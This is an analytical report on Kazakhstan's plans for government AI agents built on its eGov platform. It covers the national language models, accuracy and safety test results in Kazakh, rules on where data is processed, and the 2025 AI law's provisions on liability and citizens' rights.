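# Kazakhstan's plan for more than 50 government AI agents

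## Online public services in Kazakhstan and what an AI agent adds

On 28 April 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, told a government meeting that more than 50 AI agents were in development, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands AI Across Key Sectors, Delivering Measurable Results*. He also said that the state planned to fill in "all types of tax reports and declarations" automatically, Жексенбай reported in *Over 50 AI Agents to Be Launched in Kazakhstan*.

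An AI agent, in this context, is software that uses a language model to carry out steps of a task, such as choosing the right public service and preparing the form. Kazakhstan, a Central Asian country of about 20 million people, already offers most of its public services online through a national system, eGov. The agents depend on eGov. For example, an agent can help someone register an address only if an online service for this exists and has a working database behind it.

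### From information portal to mobile app

eGov began as a place to look things up. A presidential decree of November 2004 set out a programme for electronic government, and the portal eGov.kz opened on 12 April 2006 with information on public services and the agencies that provide them. Electronic services came next, according to the portal's official history, eGov.kz's *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026), then services with online payment, and later bundles that join several procedures around one event in a person's life. Parents can register a birth, for example, and in the same sitting apply for benefits and a kindergarten place.

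A portal that issues documents, rather than only providing information, must know who is using it. Kazakhstan's National Certification Authority provides digital signatures for this purpose. Each signer has a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. The signer's software uses the private key to compute a string of characters from the document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the string came from that private key and that nobody has altered the document since. The authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular person. In 2020 the state added biometric identification, which recognises people by a physical feature such as the face. According to the portal, this made services much easier to reach.

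The first mobile app, mGov, came out in 2012, and its successor, eGov Mobile, followed on 2 October 2019, according to eGov.kz's overview of its platforms. A few months later the pandemic kept people away from government offices, and eGov became the main channel between citizens and the state. Users now also have 39 kinds of digital document, which the Prime Minister's office describes as full replacements for the paper versions.

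### Use, and the UN ranking

By April 2026, eGov.kz had over 15 million registered users and had provided 508 million services since its launch, 111 million of them through the mobile app. Birbayeva (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rises to 16th Place in UN E-Government Development Index* that it had more than 16.4 million registered users by November.

Officials give several figures for the share of services available online. According to the portal's history, it is around 90% of more than 1,300 services, and the prime minister's office gives 90.4%. Marabai gives a higher figure, 93%, in *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*, which Euronews ran as partner content under the label "In partnership with", so its claims deserve the caution due to promotion. These percentages count kinds of service. A permit that a dozen firms need each year counts as much as a certificate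 that millions of people request, so "90% online" does not mean that people make 90% of their applications online. The prime minister's office also says that 95.9% of services are available by smartphone. Since a service on a smartphone is already online, this percentage must have a different base from the 90.4%, perhaps the online services alone.

The counts of services delivered are harder to reconcile. Birbayeva reports more than 51 million through eGov from January to October 2026, nearly two-thirds of them by smartphone. On 28 July 2026, Astana TV's *Қазақстан электрондық үкімет бойынша ең үздік 25 елдің қатарына кірді* (2026) reported 51.5 million since the start of 2025. If both figures count the same thing, Kazakhstanis obtained about as many services between August and October 2026 as in the whole of 2025, which is hard to believe. The July report describes an August update of the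 app in the past tense, so its count may date from 2025. In that case, use of eGov has been roughly steady.

Officials often cite the United Nations' outside assessment of the system. The UN publishes an E-Government Development Index every two years. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) defines it as the average of three indices, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. Kazakhstan ranked 83rd in the index in 2003, 46th in 2010, 28th in 2022 and 24th in 2024.

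The portal contributed little to the most recent of those gains. Between 2022 and 2024, Kazakhstan's score for online services barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.939, and its score for human capital fell from 0.902 to 0.840. The rise in the average came almost entirely from telecommunications, which went from 0.752 to 0.924. The UN adjusts its method with each edition, so some of these changes may be due to the method. eGov.kz noted at the time that the country had climbed 23 places in telecommunications, to 41st.

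The ministry announced that Kazakhstan placed 16th in 2026, with a score of 0.9363, up from 0.9009 two years earlier. Xinhua's report on the UN's 19 November release of the results, *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), lists Kazakhstan as one of three countries that entered the top rating class for the first time. That class has 21 members, which is consistent with 16th place, but the ministry is the only source here for the exact rank. The ministry again reported a large gain in connectivity, from 41st to 13th. Better networks matter a good deal to villagers who want to use eGov, but a high rank is not evidence that an AI assistant gives correct answers.

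### How an online service works

After the applicant signs in, eGov links the session to one person in the state's registers. The applicant then chooses a service and fills in a form. The state already holds much of the information the form requires, but separate agencies keep the population register, the property records and the tax accounts.

The e-Government Gateway connects the agencies' systems. The system that handles the application sends a query in an agreed format, the gateway passes it to the agency that holds the record, and the reply returns by the same route. The citizen no longer has to carry a certificate from one office to another. The responsible agency then decides on the application. Software can handle a request for a simple register extract alone, but an official has to review cases where the rules leave room for judgement. The applicant receives the result as a digitally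 signed electronic document, which a bank or an employer can verify.

Online public services work only as well as the slowest database they depend on. Rubina Lozovaya, who is in charge of data management at Bank CenterCredit, told a conference in Almaty in September 2026 that fewer customers complete what they came to do when a state database fails to respond or responds even a few minutes late (Аскаров, 2026, *Казахстан вошел в мировой топ-10 по онлайн-госуслугам. Что улучшать дальше?*). The bank's app offers 45 public services, and users had opened that section 3 million times since January. An AI agent has the same weakness, because it may interpret a request correctly and still be unable to help if the property register does not respond.

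In August 2026 Madiyev told ministers that the gateway's capacity had grown 2.5 times, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. State bodies must also now build their systems on one platform, QazTech, which includes a shared channel for exchanging data. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform* dates the switch to 1 April 2026. The title is somewhat overstated, since in August Madiyev still described the transfer of state information systems as under way.

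Responsibility for public services is split between a ministry and two state-owned organisations. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development sets policy. According to an official plan on the State Revenue Committee's website, it was to be created in September 2025 from the former Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry. Its head was to hold the rank of deputy prime minister. National Information Technologies, a state company better known as NITEC, operates the portal and its components and develops AI tools for them. The "Government for Citizens" State Corporation runs the Public Service Centers, where people apply in person.

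An April 2026 overview from the Kazakh Prime Minister's office describes the ministry as both the regulator and the technological operator of the state's digital transformation. This may speed up decisions, but it also means that the ministry reports on the performance of agents it is responsible for.

### Three ways to register an address

Suppose someone has moved to a new flat and must register the address. Before eGov, they had to visit an office. At a Public Service Center, the visitor explains the situation to a member of staff, who knows which procedure applies, asks for whatever is missing and enters the application. The visitor has to travel to the center and wait in a queue.

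According to eGov.kz, people can now register a place of residence online from home in a few minutes. But online applicants don't have a member of staff who knows the procedure to guide them. They have to find the right service among more than a thousand, often listed under its official name, and understand every field in the form. Someone who has moved permanently may need a different service from someone staying for three months, and users have to know this themselves.

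*AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (Pokidaev, 2026) gives the example of a person writing "I need to register my address" to eGov GPT, the assistant that the government launched in April 2026. The agent identifies the procedure, helps to prepare the application and guides it through the government's systems. Everything behind the form stays the same, including the gateway, the registers and the agency that decides. The agent does roughly what a member of staff used to do, matching a person's description of a problem to a procedure on the state's list.

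Dmitry Mun, a vice-minister, wants to go further and have the state offer people services before they ask. In spring 2026 he described this as a move from a "digital state" to an "assistant state", according to El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026). In the case of the new flat, the state would notice the move and offer the registration.

### What officials call an agent

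The word "agent" covers very different software in Kazakhstan. One example in Madiyev's April speech was an assistant that gives advice on tax reporting around the clock, which is very different from filing a declaration. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many can do more than answer questions. A useful distinction is between chatbots that answer questions, assistants that prepare applications, and systems that act across several agencies.

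All of them rely on a large language model, a program that generates replies using patterns learned from large amounts of text. The model has no built-in access to current law. If someone asks which documents they need to register an address, it generates a likely answer from those patterns. The answer may describe last year's rules or a requirement that never existed.

The usual way to reduce a chatbot's errors is *retrieval*. A search program finds passages relevant to the question in a collection of official texts, and the model uses them to write its answer. When a rule changes, the operator can update the collection without changing the model. NITEC's assistant for citizens' appeals appears to work this way, since eGov.kz says that it drafts replies from a common knowledge base and a database of legal acts. (Agencies can also train that model further on their past replies, a different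 technique that changes the model itself.) Retrieval doesn't eliminate errors, because the search may find the wrong passage, the collection may be out of date, or the model may misread a correct text.

Someone therefore has to keep checking the answers. Astana Hub, the national technology park, reported on an early "AI agent" that helped people obtain public services. Staff at the Public Service Centers asked it hundreds of questions every day to find where it did badly, and the developers used the results to train it further. The staff were sensible testers because they hear how citizens phrase their questions.

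An assistant that prepares an application has to turn a user's sentence into the exact code of a service and the exact contents of each field, and it has to obtain data that the applicant has not typed in. For this, developers give the model *tool use*, the ability to call another system. The model writes a short structured request, such as "look up the registered address of this user". Ordinary software checks that the request is permitted, runs it and returns the result for the model to use in its next step, so the model never opens the database itself. Developers decide which tools the model has. If it has a tool for reading the address register but none for changing it, it cannot change anyone's address, whatever a user persuades it to write.

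At this level, the person still sees the completed form before it is sent. They can catch a mistake, such as a wrong flat number, if they read the form before pressing "confirm".

The most ambitious agents handle a case from beginning to end. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) reserves the word "agentic" for AI that can "autonomously execute end-to-end, multi-step workflows". Kazakhstan's candidate is AlemGPT. In April 2026 eGov.kz described it as a platform still in testing that would take users "from request to result", while Marabai's partner article presents it as already launched. According to the article, it draws on personal and family data and combines services from several government systems. A NITEC manager says in the same article that this is appealing because citizens now face more than 400 services spread over 20 systems.

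After a birth, such a system might register the child, apply for the benefit and put the child on the kindergarten list, with each step relying on the one before. If each step in a five-step process is done correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole process is correct only about 77% of the time. A mistake at the first step may also reach three agencies before anyone notices it. The UN's 2026 survey, which expects some governments to move in this direction, says public officials must keep responsibility for decisions and safeguards must be open to audit, Xinhua reported.

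## The first assistants and the language models behind them, 2024 to 2025

eGov AI, the first assistant that citizens could use, grew out of an overdue rebuilding of the eGov portal. In 2025 Madiyev told a government session that the portal still ran on technology from 2013 and was working at the limit of its capacity, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Innovations in public services*. Developers had begun to modernise it. They had also made a virtual assistant, which a focus group of 2,000 users was testing.

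On 14 August 2025, eGov (2025) announced that the eGov AI assistant was in the eGov Mobile app, next to the search bar. The app had over 11 million users by then. When a user types a question about a public service, eGov AI explains in plain language what to do, but the user still has to find the form and fill it in.

### How state bodies build an agent

NITEC, the state company that runs eGov, also develops and operates the National AI Platform. In *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*, the company describes it as "a factory for building AI assistants for government agencies". A ministry that wants an agent can use the platform's models, data and processors instead of buying its own.

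*Национальная Платформа ИИ*, slides for a December 2025 webinar of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives the fullest account of the process. A government agency first needs an approved "case passport" for the task it wants to hand over, and 38 projects had one. The developers then assemble a dataset, which for a public-service agent might contain the relevant rules, typical questions and correct answers. Three projects were at this stage. Another 20 had access to the platform or to its graphics processors, the chips that run language models, and 11 were in development or further training.

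In further training, developers show an existing model examples of questions with good answers and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it produces similar answers. Only eGov AI had passed this stage. It was moving to a "service architecture", which presumably means that other government programs will be able to send it requests.

The stages add up to 35 projects, three short of the 38 approved. They also don't cover every tool the state was using. The same slides describe several others, including an assistant for citizens' appeals that had been running since May 2025 and a tax consultant with 60% accuracy that had collected 1,196 user reviews.

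One of the more ambitious tools looks for contradictions and duplicates in regulations. It went through 357 legal acts in five fields, from construction to ecology, and found 7,466 separate requirements. It proposed repealing, changing or replacing about 4,600 of them, or 62%. In ecology the share was 82%. Kazakhstan's environmental rules may need that much revision, or the tool may be flagging too much. The slides don't give the number of proposals that lawyers accepted after reading them, which would help in judging the tool.

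As the platform's legal operator, NITEC also collects and stores "data libraries", which are structured datasets for training, testing and running models. According to NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure*, managing these libraries includes keeping the data accurate and current, anonymising it and controlling access.

### How accurate was eGov AI?

eGov AI began badly. In the first round of tests it answered 48.2% of questions correctly, according to the ITU slides. The second round brought 71.7% and the third 75.3%. The slides then give a figure of 86% from manual testing by staff of the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centers. Staff also tested a Kazakh-language version by hand, and it scored 84% on 2,475 questions, which is about 2,079 right answers and 396 wrong ones.

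Vice-minister Mun cited an accuracy of 75% while Madiyev still headed the old digital ministry, Astana Hub reported. The third round therefore probably took place before the ministry changed in September 2025. The developers relied on daily test questions from center staff to raise the accuracy further.

This is a sensible way to improve an assistant, but it makes the assistant's performance hard to measure. If staff pick questions they expect it to get wrong, the score will be lower than in everyday use. If the developers train the assistant on those questions and then ask them again, the score will be too high. Developers usually avoid the second problem by setting aside questions they never use in training. The slides don't show how the questions were chosen, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

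The jump from 75.3% to 86% is especially hard to interpret. The assistant may have improved, or the staff may have marked more generously than whoever judged the earlier rounds. If someone asks how to register at a new address, and the assistant names the right service but lists a document the state no longer requires, markers would disagree about whether the answer is correct. The slides don't define a correct answer or give the number of questions behind the 86%.

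The number of questions matters because a small test can give a high score by luck. For the Kazakh version's 84% score, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,475), or about 1.4 percentage points. This holds only if the 2,475 questions were a random sample of what people ask. An 86% score would have a margin of about 2 points on 1,000 questions and about 7 on 100. So the two-point gap between 86% and 84% is no evidence that the assistant is worse in Kazakh, nor is it good evidence that the two versions are equal.

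In April 2026, Mun said that users had consulted the assistant in eGov Mobile over two million times, according to El.kz. If each consultation was a single question and the assistant did as well as in the tests, it would have given about 280,000 wrong answers at 86% accuracy, or about 494,000 at 75.3%.

The real number could be lower, because ten services made up 80% of all requests at the centers in 2024, and an assistant that handles those ten well will do better in daily use than on a broad test. It could also be higher, because people ask follow-up questions and often phrase them less clearly than center staff would. Some wrong answers also do far more harm than others. A user who gets the wrong service name will probably notice when the form opens, but someone who takes a day off work and brings the wrong papers has wasted the trip and the day off.

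### KazLLM, AlemLLM and the foreign models they build on

Before the government had an assistant, it asked the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University in Astana to build it a language model. The institute developed the model, KazLLM, between April and December 2024. KazLLM has two versions, one with 8 billion parameters for a powerful desktop computer and one with 70 billion for a data center.

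ISSAI built both models on Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta lets others download and modify. According to Astana Hub's *KazLLM project in 2024*, the training text contained 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. About 7.5 billion of these were for the last stage, in which the model learns to follow instructions.

A private telecommunications company gave the KazLLM team access to eight servers, ISSAI (2026) recalled, while Meta had used more than 16,000 processors for Llama. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta because KazLLM builds on its work. On the tests that ISSAI used, the larger KazLLM beat the original Llama and came close to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. ISSAI had translated many of those tests into Kazakh, using both machine and human translation. The translated tests measure how well a model reasons in Kazakh,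 but not whether it can identify the documents a Kazakh registry office requires.

ISSAI then gave Astana Hub a non-exclusive licence to KazLLM at the end of December 2024, and nobody asked the institute to develop the model further. In February 2026 ISSAI said it did not know where anyone was using it. NITEC lists KazLLM as a model for government services, which does not contradict ISSAI's statement. But a language model quickly becomes outdated without updates, and ISSAI counted about five major releases from OpenAI in the 13 months after KazLLM.

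AlemLLM came next, and El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) connects it with a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI. Astana Hub adapted the model with technical support from 01.AI and opened it to the public in August 2025, according to The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available*.

AlemLLM has 247 billion parameters, making it much larger than KazLLM, but it uses only 22 billion of them at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks, with a component that selects a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the whole model has to be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 494 gigabytes, and the launch instructions spread it over eight graphics processors.

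El.kz reported that AlemLLM outperformed both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in Kazakh. AlemLLM's own documentation, from Astana Hub, supports only part of this claim. It compares AlemLLM with seven other models on six standard tests, but Gemini isn't one of them. AlemLLM had the highest average in Kazakh, 0.826 out of 1, against 0.776 for GPT-4o, which was over a year old by then. It came first on only two of the tests.

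01.AI's Yi-Lightning came second, with 0.812. El.kz writes that developers created AlemLLM on "the YuAI Lightning platform", which looks like a misspelling of Yi-Lightning. If AlemLLM did start from Yi-Lightning, adapting it to Kazakh raised its score by little more than 0.01.

NITEC's third "national" model, Sherkala, comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and two companies, Inception and Cerebras. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a further 45.3 billion tokens in Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish, according to *Sherkala-Chat* (2025). Sherkala is small enough for an agency to run on its own equipment.

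Officials also use a tool that writes up the minutes of government meetings and runs on Gemma 27B, an open Google model with no Kazakh label. The ITU slides don't show which model eGov AI uses, so eGov AI's scores can't be credited to KazLLM or AlemLLM.

### Why Kazakh is harder than Russian

Models have much less text to learn from in Kazakh than in Russian or English. El.kz (2026) lists grammar, idioms, historical context and legal terminology as common sources of error. Errors in legal terminology matter most for public services.

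Training on more Kazakh text improves a model's Kazakh. On Astana Hub's tests, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.639 in Kazakh and 0.752 in Russian. KazLLM, which ISSAI made by training Llama further, scored 0.766 in Kazakh, almost 0.13 higher, and 0.748 in Russian, about the same as before.

Kazakh is also difficult for language models because it builds long words by adding one ending after another. *Үй* means "house" and *үйлерімізде* means "in our houses", with separate endings for the plural, "our" and "in". Russian uses three words for this, all of them common. A Kazakh noun can take so many combinations of endings that some rarely or never appear in a model's training data.

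A program called a tokenizer cuts words into pieces before a language model reads them. Tukenov (2026), in *SozKZ*, argues that the tokenizers of multilingual models are poorly suited to languages like Kazakh. A tokenizer built mainly on English text tends to cut a Kazakh word into many small fragments that don't match its endings, so the model has more to process and less to learn from. Tukenov made a tokenizer for Kazakh and trained small models from scratch on 9 billion Kazakh tokens. The largest, with 600 million parameters, correctly answered 30.3% of multiple-choice questions on Kazakh culture, close to the 32.0% scored by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Both scores are too low for either model to be of much use to a citizen, but the result suggests that a suitable tokenizer can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

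Many Kazakhstanis switch between Kazakh and Russian within a sentence, and in informal messages they often replace specifically Kazakh letters with similar Russian ones. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) examined how software identifies the languages in such text. The program identified a short Kazakh phrase as Kyrgyz, a related language, when it was written with *к* and *у* in place of *қ* and *ұ*, but as Kazakh when it had the correct letters. An assistant that detects the language first and then picks a model or a set of documents could therefore pick the wrong one.

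### Tests of language models in Kazakh

How much worse language models perform in Kazakh varies widely between models. In *Large Language Models in Educational Measurement of Kazakh Language Proficiency*, Baizhanov, Sabyrov and colleagues gave five models 138 multiple-choice questions from the Kazakh-language section of the 2024 Unified National Test, the university entrance exam for school leavers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, answered less than 40% correctly. KazLLM and Sherkala are built on the Llama 3.1 family, so their developers had much to improve.

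Multiple-choice scores also hide failures to answer in the right language. In *TUMLU* (2025), a test of 12 models in eight Turkic languages, models often picked the right answer but wrote it in a related language with more speakers. A pensioner who asks about a benefit in Kazakh would get little help from an answer in Turkish, even if a researcher could mark it correct.

In a newer test, *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) put 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model graded each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness against a list of acceptable responses. The average total score was 90.7% in English and 76.9% in Kazakh.

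Much of this gap comes from one model, Aya Expanse. Its developers advertise broad language coverage, but its score fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh, largely because it kept writing in Kyrgyz. Without Aya Expanse, the gap shrinks from 13.8 points to about 6. For the five models trained mainly on English, the gap was 4 points. So the best commercial models of early 2026 were already good in Kazakh, at least on these 50 questions.

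Beibitkhan also warns of a "fluency illusion", in which a model writes natural Kazakh but gets the facts wrong. The averages are weak evidence of this, since fluency fell almost as much as accuracy (11 points compared with 13). But accuracy in Kazakh averaged only 65.5%, so anyone who judges an answer by how official it sounds is at real risk of being misled.

Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025), in *Qorǵau*, tested whether 12 models give harmful answers. They wrote about 3,800 prompts in Kazakh and 4,400 in Russian, on subjects from privacy and illegal acts to false legal information and Kazakhstan's politics. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judges on about 90% of a sample. It rated 96.5% of the Kazakh answers from Anthropic's Claude as safe, compared with 88.1% from the larger KazLLM and 87.1% from Sherkala.

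The smaller KazLLM scored 74.8%, while the Llama model of the same size, without the Kazakh training, scored 85.9%. Training a model further can weaken the safeguards its makers built in, and this may have happened here. The same could happen on the National AI Platform, where further training is a routine stage of making an agent. An agency that adapts a model to its own subject should retest it for safety, even if the original did well.

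Of 500 prompts that mixed Kazakh and Russian, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 86 unsafely, compared with 50 in Kazakh and 34 in Russian. GPT-4o gave 19 unsafe answers to the mixed prompts, compared with 8 in Kazakh and 27 in Russian. GPT-4o's low count in Kazakh may reflect poor comprehension. Goloburda and colleagues suspect that models sometimes fail to understand a Kazakh prompt and reply with harmless generalities, which the test would count as safe even though they wouldn't help a citizen with a real question.

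*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) has 5,717 Kazakh prompts written in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of them, and between 5.5% and 53.8% depending on the category. The earlier test counted a harmless answer as safe whether or not the model refused, so GPT-4o's 95.8% there is consistent with these refusal rates. By 2026 GPT-4o was an old model, and its scores in both tests are mainly of historical interest. None of these studies tested AlemLLM.

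### Domestic supercomputers and an assistant inside ChatGPT

Kazakhstan has two supercomputers for this work, both with NVIDIA H200 processors. Alem.Cloud opened in 2025 for state agencies, universities and businesses, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Kazakhstan*. It runs at 20.48 petaflops, or about 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and Al-Farabium runs at 17.93 petaflops. NITEC ranks them 104th and 122nd in TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A banner on one of its pages gives 86th and 103rd, probably from an earlier edition of the list. In February 2026 the ministry still described the country's machines as among the top 100, according to El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026).

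TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations, so the ranks are a poor guide to how many citizens an assistant could serve at once. The location of the machines matters more to the government. In August 2026 Rostislav Konyashkin, the first vice-minister, said that government employees cannot use AI models that process data on servers outside Kazakhstan, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (2026). He said that having a supercomputer in the country allows officials to safely use AI to summarise letters, analyse requests and translate documents.

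Before the translation tool was introduced, officials risked the kind of leak the rule is meant to prevent. According to the ITU slides, they relied on translation websites and had to copy documents from protected machines to other computers to use them. The new translator runs inside the government's closed network, and its users include the president's administration and the interior ministry.

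Konyashkin said the rule concerns where a model processes data, not which country the model comes from. For this purpose, a "national" model is one that the state can run in Kazakhstan. Gemma is American, but an agency that runs it on a server in Astana sends no data to Google. The same goes for KazLLM, which is built on an American model, and for AlemLLM.

ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's own servers abroad, yet the government offered a version of eGov AI inside it. OpenAI lets outsiders give ChatGPT their own instructions and reference material and publish the result as a separate assistant. The slides describe "eGov AI (based on GPT)" as a custom agent of this kind, open to a wide audience.

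The state had already put public services into banking apps because people were using those apps anyway, and an assistant in ChatGPT follows the same logic. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of AI-chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan. Madiyev told President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev that more than 600,000 people used domestic models, but Tokayev wanted the minister's figures checked, Astakhov reports in *We Need to Check That*.

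It is also compatible with a literal reading of the rule. Konyashkin spoke about government employees, whereas here a citizen chooses to ask a foreign company's chatbot about public services. An assistant that explains which documents a service requires can work from published rules without access to state registers.

A second assistant, Qazaq Law, is harder to reconcile with the rule as Konyashkin stated it in August 2026. It also runs on GPT and advises citizens on legislation, and people had used it more than 5,000 times by the time of the slides. One of the slides' examples is a request to draft the legal acts needed for driverless vehicles, which is a job for officials. According to the slide, the agent proposed legal acts for flying vehicles. Under Konyashkin's rule, an official could no longer make this request in ChatGPT, even with no confidential document involved.

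A citizen asking about a disability benefit may well add a diagnosis or an identity number to get a more precise answer, and in ChatGPT those details go to OpenAI. The slides list information security as one reason for offering the assistant in ChatGPT but don't explain how doing so would protect such details.

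## The rules on AI and personal data, 2025 to 2026

When eGov AI began answering citizens' questions in August 2025, Kazakhstan had a 2013 personal data law but no law on artificial intelligence. President Tokayev signed one on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Kazakhstan and Russia. A Digital Code and stricter personal data rules followed in July 2026, and most of the data rules applied from 25 August.

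These laws give people fairly clear rights when software makes a decision about them. eGov AI only gives advice, and the laws protect people much less when they act on advice that is wrong.

### What the AI law requires

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts AI systems into three risk classes according to what would happen if they broke down or stopped. The failure of a minimal-risk system would hardly affect users. The failure of a medium-risk system could make its users less effective or cause moral harm or material damage. The failure of a high-risk system could cause an emergency, or serious harm to defence, the economy or people's lives.

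The owner or holder of a system (roughly, a holder controls it without owning it) chooses its risk class under separate classification rules, so a ministry classifies its own assistant. The definitions also cover crashes better than mistakes. An assistant that runs without interruption but tells thousands of people the wrong deadline could arguably still count as minimal-risk.

A separate scale classifies systems by autonomy. Low-autonomy systems only make recommendations, and a person always decides. Medium-autonomy systems make decisions that a person can correct or cancel. High-autonomy systems make decisions that nobody can correct or cancel, and other laws must set the conditions for these systems. eGov AI has low autonomy. An agent that filed a family's applications would have medium autonomy, as long as someone could undo the result.

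The law bans seven functions. Nobody may build or run a system that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, or sorts people by biometric data to discriminate against them. Systems may not process personal data illegally or produce content that other laws prohibit. The bans on scoring people by their social behaviour and on reading emotions without consent allow exceptions set out in other laws. Since the state writes those laws, these two bans restrict ministries less than companies.

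Users must be notified when AI provides a service. Material that imitates a real person or shows events that never happened also needs a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can easily notice. A deepfake of a minister would need the mark and the warning, while a chatbot's explanation of how to get a certificate needs only the general notice.

The AI law is weakest on checking whether a system works well. It requires an audit only from owners who want their high-risk systems on the public lists of "trusted" systems that agencies in each sector compile. The auditor examines the quality and legality of the training data and looks for banned functions, in addition to the usual checks for information systems. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *Digital Code* (2026) lets owners order an independent quality audit of how a system functions but doesn't require one. Security testing is separate,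 and mandatory for some systems. A ministry that classes its assistant as medium-risk therefore doesn't need an audit, and the assistant can't join a trusted list even with excellent results.

The duty to suspend a system is also narrow. An owner who finds a risk that a system will perform one of the banned functions must act at once, switching it off if necessary. Wrong answers fall under general risk management instead, which requires owners to identify risks, take measures against them and update the assessment at least once a year.

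The AI law has no explicit rule on logs, but other rules require some logging. The Digital Code requires state bodies' systems to record access automatically. Since 12 July 2026, organisations that hold restricted personal data must also keep event logs for their databases, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Such logs show who opened a record, but they need not include what an assistant told a citizen, which the citizen would want as evidence after a wrong answer.

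### Who is responsible for an agent

Nearly all the duties fall on owners and holders. A state body that owns or holds an agent must manage the agent's risks, protect it from intrusion and failure, keep documentation and help users. It must also let users read a user agreement before they use the agent, and it is responsible for ensuring that the agent's results comply with Kazakhstan's legislation.

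The AI law neither defines "developer" nor lists a developer's duties. A software firm that builds an agent for a ministry shares the general responsibility of everyone who creates or runs AI systems, each according to their role. The contract has to set any more specific duties. NITEC has a separate role as operator of the National AI Platform, and the law requires state bodies to give it access to their data.

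A ministry's duties are less clear when NITEC owns an agent and provides it to the ministry as a service, as the Digital Code allows. The ministry might then be only a "user" under the AI law, with few duties, even if citizens see its name on the screen. State bodies already have to enter their systems in a shared catalogue, and publishing each agent's owner from it would remove the doubt.

### What a citizen can claim

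The Digital Code gives people three rights when software makes a decision and no human assesses the circumstances or approves the result. They can find out that software was used, get an explanation of the main factors, and ask for a specialist to review the decision if it affects their rights or has legal consequences. But these rights apply only "in the cases and in the manner" that other legislation prescribes.

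They are also easy to lose, because a decision arguably stops being fully automated once an official approves the software's proposal with one click, even if the official never opened the file. This matters for decisions on benefits, where an official has the final say.

The personal data law adds a right to object. Since January 2026, its Article 19-1 has banned automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person consents or another law allows it. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the rule as a prohibition on decisions based solely on automated processing, which sounds firmer than the January text, under which an app can ask for consent on its first screen. The organisation processing the data must explain the procedure and its possible consequences. It has three working days to consider an objection, and the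 person can appeal against its actions.

Other remedies predate the AI law. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *Administrative Procedural and Process-Related Code* (2020) governs citizens' dealings with state bodies, including hearings, complaints and court claims for damages. The AI law refers to the Civil Code for harm that an AI system causes. People can claim compensation under the personal data law for material and moral harm if someone has violated their rights to their data.

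### If an assistant gives the wrong deadline

Suppose a woman asks a government AI assistant how long she has to file a document. The assistant tells her 15 working days, but the legal limit is 10. She files on day 14, and the agency rejects the document as late.

She can complain about the rejection, as she could before assistants existed. But the agency applied the deadline correctly, so she has to argue that the state should bear the consequences of its own assistant's mistake.

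She could cite the AI law, which requires an AI system's results to comply with legislation and makes the owner responsible for this. Giving a wrong statutory deadline arguably breaks that rule. She could also argue that trust in an official assistant deserves protection under the administrative code's article on the "right to trust".

The agency has answers to both points. Owners can set conditions for using their systems, so the user agreement may have included a term that answers were for reference only. The agency could also argue that the legality rule is about prohibited content, and that a chat message is not an official decision anyone can rely on. If NITEC owns the assistant, the agency could add that she is complaining to the wrong body. Her argument is reasonable, but these laws do not clearly settle the matter in her favour.

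The right to human review doesn't help her, because the assistant made no decision. She can ask for an explanation of a result that affects her rights, though the user agreement partly determines how she gets it. To claim compensation, she would have to prove what the assistant said, which a screenshot would help with, and that it caused her loss. If she was in hospital until day 14 and could not have filed earlier, the wrong answer caused her no loss.

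If she instead files on day 9 and the agency's software misreads the date and automatically rejects the document, she can ask for the main factors behind the rejection and for a specialist to review it, subject to the detailed rules. So a mistake about the same deadline gives her more rights when an automated system decides her case than when a chatbot advises her. The state could close much of this gap by extending a deadline whenever its records show that an official assistant misstated it.

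### The constitutional right and the April instruction

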